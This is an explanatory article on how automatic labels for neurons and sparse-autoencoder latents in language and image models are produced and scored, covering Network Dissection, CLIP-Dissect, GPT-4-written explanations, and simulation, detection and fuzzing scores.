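# Automatic labelling of learned features in generative models: how labels are made, how they are checked and where they mislead

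## What a feature label claims

Automatic labelling uses one model to write short descriptions of the internal parts of another. It is a method in AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A language model contains many simple units, each of which computes a single number from the text the model is reading. Some units give high numbers only on a recognisable kind of text, such as French or dates. A label describes that kind of text in a phrase or sentence. Researchers hope this will let people follow part of what the model is doing without relying on its output alone. They also label units in image generators, where a label describes something visible, like a tree.

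For years people labelled units by hand, looking at the inputs that produced a unit's highest values and guessing what they had in common. This is too slow for a whole model. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total. At five minutes per neuron, labelling them all would take 25,600 hours, nearly thirteen years of full-time work. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from 2023, included labels written by GPT-4 for every one of them. Catalogues have grown since. In November 2026 *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing units and their labels, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the site's community.

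### Neurons, directions and latents

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and its layers add to this vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face site, compares it to a memory that every block of the model reads from and writes to. Attention blocks carry information from one position to another. MLP blocks, also called feed-forward blocks, work on one position at a time and contain the neurons.

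If x is the vector that an MLP block reads, the block's output is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) vᵢ + b, where aᵢ(x) = φ(kᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Neuron i has an input vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ, both fixed once training ends; b and cᵢ are learned constants. The product kᵢ · x measures how far x points in the direction of kᵢ. The function φ is nonlinear, in the simplest case ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Its output, aᵢ(x), is the neuron's activation. The block multiplies vᵢ by this number and adds the product to the residual stream, along with the products from all the other neurons. The input therefore affects only how much of vᵢ the neuron adds. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer as this kind of sum, typically with four times as many neurons as x has entries. The earlier *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value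 Memories* (2020) conjectures that kᵢ works as a key that detects some pattern in the text so far, and vᵢ as a value that favours the tokens likely to come next.

In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. This rule works well enough for older models. Many recent ones compute the activation as the product of a gate and a signal, so it can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron adds its output vector in the opposite direction.

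Much interpretability research relies on the idea that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation vector extends further in that direction when the text has more of the property. The word "feature" is used for both the property and the direction. Neurons are the obvious directions to try. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the activation function φ acts on each neuron's value separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from all other directions. But a property need not lie along one of those axes. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated properties polysemantic.

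The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap a little. For example, two neurons can be drawn as the axes of a plane, with five feature directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If one feature is on at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though the neighbouring feature is absent. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU removes this false reading. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are on, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and some of it remains. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is off most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks of this sort and found that a network with room for two features kept only the two most important when features were dense,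 but began to store extra features, despite the interference, when they were sparse.

Researchers dispute whether this happens in real models. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier behind some of the most famous polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In one of them, features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, a network whose only neuron is either on or off. The network sees four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts the next token correctly in A but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts,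 for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to unpack the overlapping directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector z, its encoder computes a number for each of many latents, and its decoder rebuilds z from them:

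fᵢ(z) = ReLU(eᵢ · (z − b) + cᵢ)

ẑ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(z) dᵢ

Here eᵢ and dᵢ are the latent's learned input and output directions, and b and cᵢ are again learned constants. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(z). The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises having many latents on at once, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. The directions dᵢ have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by making the numbers fᵢ(z) smaller and the directions longer. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons; Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. A latent has the same form as a neuron, an input-dependent number times a fixed direction, and the same labelling methods work on both. Unlike a neuron, though, a latent is part of an approximation to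 the model rather than the model itself.

### Four claims in one phrase

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) set out what would have to hold for a unit's label to be true. They treat the label "years between 2000 and 2003" as a set of strings that includes "2000", "2001" and "the year before 2002". The set is infinite because there are endless ways to refer to a year, so a tester can check only a finite sample. They remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations", and even this simple label is open to interpretation. They take "between" to include both end years, which English does not guarantee, and one could argue about whether the 2001 in a film title counts.

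Once the set is fixed, a researcher who attaches the label to a unit may be claiming any of the following:

1. The unit fires on all inputs that fit the label.
2. The unit fires only on inputs that fit the label.
3. The unit fires more strongly the better an input fits.
4. The unit pushes the model's output in a matching way.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A unit that fires on every year from 1990 to 2010 fires on all the right years, but also on many others. A unit that fires only on "2001" avoids the wrong years but misses the rest of the right ones.

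Huang and colleagues combine "all" and "only" into one condition, that the unit's activation on each string in a test set is above zero if and only if the string belongs to the label's set. The test set needs both strings that fit the label and strings that do not, such as the years 2000 to 2003 plus "pizza" and "$5.75". Suppose the unit fires on 2000, 2001 and 2002, misses 2003, and fires on the other two strings. Three of the four strings that fit the label activate the unit, so the label's precision is 3/4. Three of the five strings that activate the unit fit the label, so its recall is 3/5. Perfect precision would establish "all" for this test set, and perfect recall would establish "only".

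Bricken and colleagues call the share of matching inputs that activate the unit "sensitivity" in *Towards Monosemanticity*, because they treat the unit as a detector of the context. Huang and colleagues call the same share "precision", because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit activates. To test whether all matching inputs activate the unit, one collects inputs that fit the label and runs the model on them. Testing whether only matching inputs activate it requires a search for anything that activates the unit, and the search may miss rare exceptions.

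Both tests treat firing as yes-or-no, but for many units the answer changes with the strength of the activation. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% at high activations. "Fires only on Arabic script" is therefore nearly true of the latent's strongest activations but false of its weakest. The third claim, about strength, allows for this because weak activations on poor matches do not count against it, but it requires some idea of what makes one match better than another. For the unit labelled "years between 2000 and 2003", a plain date like "March 2002" is presumably a better match than a room number.

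The claim about output is separate from the claim about inputs, because a unit could meet every condition on its inputs and still do nothing of interest. Huang and colleagues distinguish what a unit encodes from what the model uses, and they propose an experiment to tell the difference. It needs a task that the model performs perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2001 is" with "2002". The experimenter first records the unit's activation on a prompt without a year, "The year after college is", then runs the original prompt with the recorded activation in place of the unit's own. If the model depends on this unit for the information that a year is present, it should stop answering "2002". In general, after any such swap the model should behave as it does on the prompt that supplied the activation. This is a severe test for a single neuron, which will fail whenever the model relies on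 several neurons together for the information.

It is also unclear which effect on the output would match a label. A unit that fires on the years 2000 to 2003 might make another year more likely, or it might favour words common in news stories from that time. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences, and a label written from the inputs would be the same either way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds the name John both when a prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label, which describes when it activates, does not mention John. It therefore helps to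 distinguish input-side labels, which describe what activates a unit, from output-side labels, which describe what the unit makes the model do.

### Labels for units and names for concepts

The labels discussed so far are neuron-level labels, which describe the behaviour of one unit, such as a neuron or a latent. A concept-level label names a category that people already use, like "dates" or "the early 2000s". The neuron-level label "years between 2000 and 2003" describes a category that nobody would have picked out without a unit that seemed to fire on it. The labeller starts from the unit and looks for words to describe it. Someone who wants to know where a model represents the early 2000s has to start from the concept and search for the units involved. They may find that the unit for 2000 to 2003 is one of dozens, or that it plays no part when the text uses the phrase "the turn of the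 millennium".

So units and concepts need not match one to one. The neuron that responds to citations and Korean text has no single concept for a label to name. In the network that Bricken and colleagues studied, no single neuron represents Arabic script. The direction of their Arabic latent has a weight of at least 0.1 on each of 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations follow the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Even an accurate list of neuron labels for that network would not show that the network represents Arabic script as a category.

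Some of the mismatch may come from the categories people use rather than from the network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept, and that responses which look unrelated at first may share a regularity. If the unit for 2000 to 2003 also fired on "2,001 metres" and "£200.30", a labeller thinking of dates would consider it polysemantic, but one thinking of digits that begin with 200 would see a single pattern. OpenAI also raises the possibility that some neurons represent single concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. No short label would be right for those neurons, but a fluent explainer would presumably still write one.

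### What people do with labels

How much a faulty label matters depends on how it is used. Monitoring a model for harmful text requires a unit that responds to all harmful text, and only harmful text, closely enough to keep missed cases and false alarms low. Steering a model by forcing a unit on requires a label that is right about the unit's effect on output, even if it describes the unit's inputs poorly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried both uses, choosing neurons by their labels, their top-activating passages and a readout of their output vectors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Because the neurons were not chosen by label alone, the results do not show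 how well labels would have worked by themselves.

Misreading a label matters more when editing a model. An engineer who wants to change what a model holds about certain years will achieve nothing by editing the unit with the matching label if that unit only responds to those years and other parts of the network produce its answers about them. Labels are safer to use in auditing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of finetuned models with those of the originals, to find behaviour that the finetuning had hidden there. In such a search, a label can help the auditor find neurons to examine, and a wrong one only wastes some time unless it leads them to skip the neuron they were looking for.

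## Matching units in image generators to a fixed list of concepts

Automatic labelling began with images. No model could yet write a usable label, so the first method picked labels from a list. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to image classifiers, and a year later Bau and others extended it to image generators.

The units in these networks are filters, small patterns of weights that the network applies at every position of a grid laid over the image. Each unit therefore produces a grid of activations for each image, called its activation map, which shows where the unit fires. If a unit fires on the trees in image after image, "tree" is a reasonable label. Checking this automatically requires images in which the trees are marked. Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into Broden, in which most images have a concept marked at every pixel. Its list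 of concepts covers 584 kinds of object, 234 parts of objects, 468 scenes, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.

### Scoring the overlap

For each unit k, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above that level, which form a mask M_k(x) for image x. The annotations give a second mask, L_c(x), containing the pixels that show concept c. The score is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, with each count added up over all images:

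IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the masks are identical and 0 when they never overlap. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, as long as that IoU is above 0.04.

In an invented example, 1,000 fully annotated images of 100 by 100 pixels contain 10 million pixels. The unit's mask covers 0.5% of them, or 50,000.

| Concept | Pixels showing it | Pixels also in the unit's mask | Pixels in either | IoU |
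|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 200,000 | 30,000 | 220,000 | 0.136 |
| leaf | 60,000 | 8,000 | 102,000 | 0.078 |
| sky | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,040,000 | 0.005 |

Both "tree" and "leaf" pass the cut-off, and "tree" becomes the label. Of the pixels in the unit's mask, 60% show a tree, but the mask covers only 15% of the tree pixels. In the terms used earlier, the label has a recall of 60% and a precision of 15%.

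The cut-off is easy to meet for some concepts and impossible for others. A unit with only 10,000 of its 50,000 pixels on trees would score 10,000/240,000, or 0.042, and still be labelled a tree unit. A unit with all its pixels on the sky would score 50,000/2,000,000, or 0.025, and get no label, because the sky is much larger than the mask. The 0.5% rule also means the label describes only the unit's strongest activations.

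Bau and colleagues used the scores to test whether single units are the right things to label. They took a layer of 256 units and rotated its axes at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carried exactly the same information, but its units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so in that network, at least, the original units were better candidates for labelling than random mixtures of them.

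*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more critical of the method. It points out that only about a quarter of the concepts on the list matched any unit, and that a match does not show that the network uses the unit for anything to do with the concept.

### Removing trees and adding doors

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into an image through a stack of layers. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) labelled units in GANs, each of which generated one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms. They compared each unit's activation map with the generated image, because these networks have no input image. They used a segmentation model, which assigns pixels to kinds of object, to mark the trees and tables in the generated images without hand annotation.

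In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. One of these units matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. In one layer of the living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas. Most units that matched objects were in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and the last layers had units that matched edges, colours and materials.

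A tree unit in a classifier fires because the image contains a tree. In a generator the unit fires before there is any image, so the label "tree" suggests that the unit helps to draw one. To test this, Bau and colleagues split a layer's activations into those of a chosen set of units, U, and the rest, r. The later layers are a function f that turns both into an image. Ablating the set means setting its activations to zero, which gives the image f(0, r). Inserting it means setting them to k, their average activation where the object is present, which gives f(k, r). The effect of the set on concept c is

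δ = E[s_c(f(k, r))] − E[s_c(f(0, r))]

where s_c marks the pixels that show c and E is the average over images and positions. Objects tended to depend on several units, so the researchers searched for sets with a large effect. They gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to increase δ while penalising large ones, and kept the top 20 units.

Ablating a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on the set. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were hard to remove from bedrooms, though. The researchers suspect that objects are hard to remove when the training photographs nearly always contain them.

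In a follow-up published in PNAS, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ablated the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees in a church generator. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and the walls and windows behind the removed trees became visible. The label was therefore right about what these units do, but nearly half of the tree pixels did not depend on them. Similarly, one unit in a kitchen generator was more active when the image had a large window, and its activation alone distinguished images with and without large windows with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the generator also drew large windows when this unit was inactive.

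A unit's effect can depend heavily on its surroundings. In both studies, the researchers forced 20 door units to the same high values at different places in church scenes. On a building, this produced a door whose size, style and orientation suited the building. It worked especially well where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, it produced almost no doors.

The formula allows this because the image depends not only on the inserted value k, which is the same everywhere, but also on r, the activations that the researchers left alone, which differ between a wall and the sky. *GAN Dissection* traced the change through the later layers. It grew up to the twelfth layer, and it affected the last layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. This places the cause somewhere after the door units but does not identify which later units suppress the door. "Door" is thus an incomplete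 output-side label. A better label, "adds a door where the surroundings allow one", is not in any list of object names.

### Replacing the annotations with an image-text model

Network Dissection can only use concepts that someone has marked in images or trained a segmentation model to mark. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes this limit, again for image classifiers, by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a piece of text into another, and its training makes the two similar when the text describes the image. Their similarity can therefore be used to score how well any word fits any image.

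The method first computes a table P with a row for each image and a column for each word, where P_ij is the product of the vector for image i and the vector for word j. It then records the unit's average activation on each image in a list q, and chooses the word whose column is most similar to q. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words and labelled five layers of a classifier in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

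The accuracy of the labels depends on how similarity between the columns is measured. This can be checked in the final layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for a known class and the correct label is the class name. Cosine similarity, computed over every image, gave the correct name for only 15.9% of units. The measure that Oikarinen and Weng adopted gave it for 95%. It uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most, favours words that CLIP rates as probable for those images, and penalises words that would suit many other units.

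That 95% comes from a test in which the list consisted of the 1,000 class names, so the right answer was always available. For the list of common words, the researchers instead measured how close in meaning the chosen word was to the class name, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average was 0.53, compared with 0.97 for the list of class names. A list of 3,000 common words gave 0.42. Units inside the network have no known correct label, but the labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

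CLIP-Dissect can also identify a unit's concept when none of the images it uses show that concept. Using a set of images without dogs, it named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units. Methods that match units to annotations can't do this, because a concept with no annotated pixels has an IoU of zero. CLIP-Dissect can do it because CLIP gives some images of other things a higher score for a particular breed, and the unit tends to be more active on those images. However, the method averages each activation map into one number, so it ignores where in the image the unit fires. It also shares CLIP's weaknesses on specialised images, such as those from astronomy.

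### When the right word is missing

All these methods label a unit with the highest-scoring entry on a list. A cut-off can reject a bad label, but it cannot supply a good one that is missing from the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a unit matching an understandable concept scores badly if Broden lacks that concept. For one unit in their classifier, a person had written "horizontal lines" and the program assigned "crosswalk". The match is real, since a crosswalk has parallel lines, but the label will make readers think of streets.

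In one layer of the living-room generator, people who looked at each unit's top-activating images agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units. The program had no confident label for 47 of those 201. One of the 47 fired on the white bars along the top and bottom of some images, for which the segmentation model had no category. The program made worse mistakes with a poorer GAN trained to draw bedrooms. The GAN's images were so distorted that the segmentation model marked sky, ground and buildings in them, and the program labelled units accordingly instead of leaving them unlabelled. Bau and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out the units whose top images looked least realistic.

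Some units that are useful to know about respond to things a list of objects would never include. The same researchers looked through top-activating images for about ten minutes and found 20 units that fired on visible flaws in the generated pictures. Ablating them reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units made no difference.

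A longer list helps, and so do combined labels such as "cat OR dog". *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers combined labels in its survey of methods, along with MILAN, which captions the images that most activate a unit and needs no list. But adding entries can also add wrong answers. If most of the images that activate a unit contain both a cat and a cardboard box, "cat" and "carton" will both score well, and nothing in those images shows which is correct.

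Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address this problem by looking at images that do not activate the unit. For each top-activating image, they find the most similar image, according to CLIP, on which the unit's activation is below its average. If the unit responds to cartons, many of these contrasting images will show cats without cartons. The method then removes from the first image's vector, p, the part that points in the same direction as the contrasting image's vector, n:

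v = p − γ (p · n) n

Both vectors have length one, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. For example, if the first coordinate stands for cartons and the second for cats, with p = (0.6, 0.8) and n = (0, 1), then "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" 0.6 before the subtraction. With γ = 1, v is (0.6, 0), so "carton" scores higher. The method adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the label closest to the total.

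Bouanani and colleagues tested the labels on units from classifiers and on SAE latents from CLIP models. They used an image generator to draw each label, then measured the unit's activation on these pictures as a share of its highest activation on real images. For one classifier, ResNet-50, both the new method and CLIP-Dissect first chose from the same long list of class names, and the shares were 34.4% and 31.1% respectively. The researchers then showed the activating and contrasting images side by side to a vision-language model, which can read images and write text, and added its suggestions to the list. The shares rose to 41.2% and 38.9%, so for this classifier, expanding the list helped more than changing the method. For example, without the contrasting images, the new method labelled a unit that fires on green sports courts "miniature golf", but it chose "green court" once that label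 was on the list.

Subtracting too much also causes errors. For a latent that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar places. Subtracting what these images shared with the elephant images removed most of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the label became "elephant tree", a kind of plant. Setting γ to 0.5 restored "African elephant". On images of skin lesions, where the activating and contrasting images had nearly identical embeddings, full subtraction gave the worst labels of any method when the list held only eight diagnoses. In all the natural-image tests, another method, Linear Explanations, better predicted how activations vary over all real images, which suggests that contrastive labels mainly describe strong activations. No people judged the labels in these experiments.

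### Latents in diffusion models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the usual text-to-image generators. They start from random noise and run the same network many times, removing some of the noise at each step. Researchers have mostly labelled SAE latents in these models rather than neurons. An early example is *One-Step is Enough* (2024), which applied SAEs to SDXL Turbo, a generator that needs only a few steps.

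Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, returned to matching masks. They generated images from 40,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had other models name and outline the objects in them. A latent received an object's name if its activation map overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5, and it could receive several names. This threshold can't be compared directly with the old cut-off of 0.04, because the maps were cut at a much lower activation level and so covered more of the image. The researchers preferred matching masks to asking a language model for a summary, which they considered too expensive for large numbers of images and prone to errors about counts and positions.

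At the first generation step, the labels of the active latents predicted roughly where objects would be in the finished image, even though the model's estimate of that image showed nothing recognisable yet. The average IoU of these predictions was about 0.26. By halfway through generation, the layout was mostly settled.

The effect of forcing a latent on depended on the step. In the early steps, Tinaz and colleagues could confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the image by strengthening the matching latents there and weakening them elsewhere. The same change in the middle or at the end did not move the object. Forcing on a latent labelled "cartoon" in the early steps changed the composition but did not make the image look like a cartoon. Doing so in the middle steps did make it look like a cartoon, and near the end it altered only small textures. However, the researchers trained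 separate SAEs for the different stages and matched latents between them by the similarity of their labels, so the early "cartoon" latent may not have corresponded to the later one.

An SAE that covers the whole process avoids this matching. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) trained one on activations from six points in the process. Much of each activation is carried over from the point before, so they first subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict and trained the SAE on the rest. Its latents were more closely tied to particular times than those of an SAE trained without the subtraction. For 59% of them, at least three-fifths of the squared change fell in one of the five intervals, compared with 37% without the subtraction. However, it reconstructed the original activations less accurately,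 explaining 47% of the variance instead of 58%. When the researchers switched the prompt partway through, the latents that changed most indicated when the switch had happened. The method can therefore add a time to a label, but the label's wording has to come from another source.

*CASL* (2026) starts with concepts that people have defined. It trains an SAE, uses supervision to link selected latents to those concepts, and then changes the linked directions to check their effect on the image. This makes a chosen concept more likely to have a usable direction, but it again limits the labels to a fixed list, and latents not linked to a listed concept stay unnamed.

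In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) labelled units in FLUX.1, a generator with 12 billion parameters, without a fixed list of concepts. A vision-language model received top-activating images, with the active regions painted blue, and wrote a free-form description. It then judged whether individual images fitted that description. SAE latents generally scored higher than MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. Steering again depended on context. Artificially activating a latent for anime style changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

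Shabalin and colleagues also tried an alternative to SAEs that needs less computation and uses stored activations as its directions. Its units scored about as well as the SAE latents, but when the researchers inspected them by hand, the units mostly picked out colours, textures and regions of the image, while the SAE latents had more often picked out objects such as hats and faces. The score measured how well a description fitted the images, so a unit for a colour could score as well as a unit for an object.

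## Writing a label in free text and scoring it by prediction

A free-text label can describe concepts that no predefined list includes, but it is harder to score because no one has marked in advance which inputs fit it. OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL scored each label by how well it helped a model predict the neuron's activations. The model saw the label but not the activations, and guessed them token by token on a passage of text. OpenAI then compared the guesses with the real values. Later methods mostly keep this approach but change how the explainer works or what the scoring model has to guess.

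### From activations to a label

The pipeline labels neurons in GPT-2 XL, the subject model. GPT-4 serves as both the explainer, which writes the labels, and the simulator, which predicts activations from them.

A program first runs the subject model on a large amount of text and records each neuron's activation at every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports using 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data, or 3.84 million tokens. For each neuron, the program then picks the five excerpts with the highest activations on any single token. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) instead gives 50,000 excerpts and a top 20. It adds that OpenAI chose top-activating excerpts because these led to better labels than random ones.

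Next, the program rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and lists each excerpt's tokens with their numbers. GPT-4 receives a few solved examples followed by these lists, and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on.

The same format works for images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses it to label SAE latents from an image model, with captions of image patches in place of tokens and activations again from 0 to 10. One open model, Gemma 4, is both explainer and simulator.

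### Predicting activations from the label

The simulator receives the label and some text, but no activations. For each token t it assigns a probability p to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities:

s(t) = Σₖ k · p(k), for k = 0, 1, …, 10

If the simulator gives a probability of 0.5 to 10, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 0, the simulated activation is 5 + 2.4 + 0 = 7.4. The label's score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations s and the true activations a:

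r = Σₜ (a(t) − ā)(s(t) − s̄) / √[Σₜ (a(t) − ā)² · Σₜ (s(t) − s̄)²]

where ā and s̄ are the averages over all the tokens. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Predictions that are all twice too high cost nothing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron fires strongly on the word "due" and more weakly on the names of months. On the six tokens of "Essays are due in September." its activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 4, 0. The explainer's label, "the word 'due'", covers only the stronger trigger, so the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The averages are 2 and 1.67, the top of the fraction is 60, and the bottom is √(56 × 83.3), or 68.3. The correlation is about 0.88, even though the label misses one of the two triggers. A label that mentioned only months would lead to the prediction 0, 0, 0, 0, 10,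 0 and a correlation of 0.29, because the score depends mostly on getting the largest activations right.

A label's score also depends on the text used for scoring. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain few activations. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. The random excerpts lower the score of a label so vague that the simulator predicts activations everywhere.

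OpenAI had a more demanding test as well, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It runs the subject model with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

ablation score = 1 − E[D(simulated)] / E[D(average)]

Here D(simulated) is the difference between the model's normal output probabilities and its output probabilities with the simulated activations in place. D(average) is the same difference with the neuron held at its average activation. If the simulated activations shift the output by 0.02 and the constant value shifts it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means that the predictions could replace the neuron's activations without changing the output. This test takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI mostly used the correlation after finding that it agreed reasonably well with the ablation score.

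Either score depends on the simulator as well as the label. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns, and that this is hard to detect because the simulator is opaque. A weak simulator can also give a good label a low score.

### How GPT-2's neurons scored

The vast majority of labels scored poorly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report an average score of 0.151 in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI describes most of these neurons as not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger subject models.

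A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 missed a description that exists, or that the simulator failed to apply a good one. OpenAI tried several changes to find out how much room for improvement there was.

The researchers tried to improve the labels by having GPT-4 revise them. GPT-4 proposed inputs that might be counterexamples to its own label, the researchers ran the subject model on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the label using the resulting activations. For example, if a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", it would not fire on a sentence about a bus stop, which would show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Revision raised the scores. More capable explainers also raised them, though only slowly, and GPT-4's labels were still worse than those written by contractors OpenAI had hired for comparison. Training the subject model with a different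 activation function helped too, which suggests that part of the difficulty lay in the neurons.

The largest gain came from labelling directions in a layer's activation space instead of individual neurons. OpenAI started from random directions and labelled each one with the usual pipeline. It then held the simulated activations fixed, adjusted the direction to increase its correlation with them, and repeated both steps. In layer 10 the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that the explainer and simulator can do well on directions that suit them. It is weaker evidence that the model uses those directions, since the procedure optimized them to score highly.

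### Replacing numbers with yes-or-no questions

Simulation is too slow and costly for SAEs with hundreds of thousands of latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation EleutherAI developed cheaper scores. A latent is exactly zero on nearly all text, so they reasoned that a label should mainly predict whether the latent is active, and only secondarily how strongly. To test a label, they give it to another model, the judge, along with some texts, and ask yes-or-no questions.

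In *detection*, the judge sees five texts in random order, some of which activate the latent, and answers 1 for each text that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't. In one example in the prompt, the label is about positions in American football, so a text about the tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1 and a text about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0.

In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. Marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a text about offensive line coaches is incorrect, even though the subject is football.

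To score a label, Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 that don't. They took ten of the activating texts from each tenth of the latent's range of activations, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The median label in their main tests had an accuracy of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned to latents at random scored 0.51 on both, close to the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing.

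They also tried a score that uses no judge. An embedding model turns the label and the texts into vectors, and the score is the chance that a random activating text is closer to the label than a random non-activating one. The table compares these methods. The costs of the first three assume Llama 3.1 70B as the judge or simulator, and the correlations are rank correlations over 800 labels.

| Score | What the scoring model receives with the label | What it returns | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with simulation |
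|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Plain text | A predicted activation for every token | $3,600 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | Texts with some tokens marked | Whether the marks are right | $676 | 0.75 |
| Detection | Plain texts | Whether each text fits | $588 | 0.44 |
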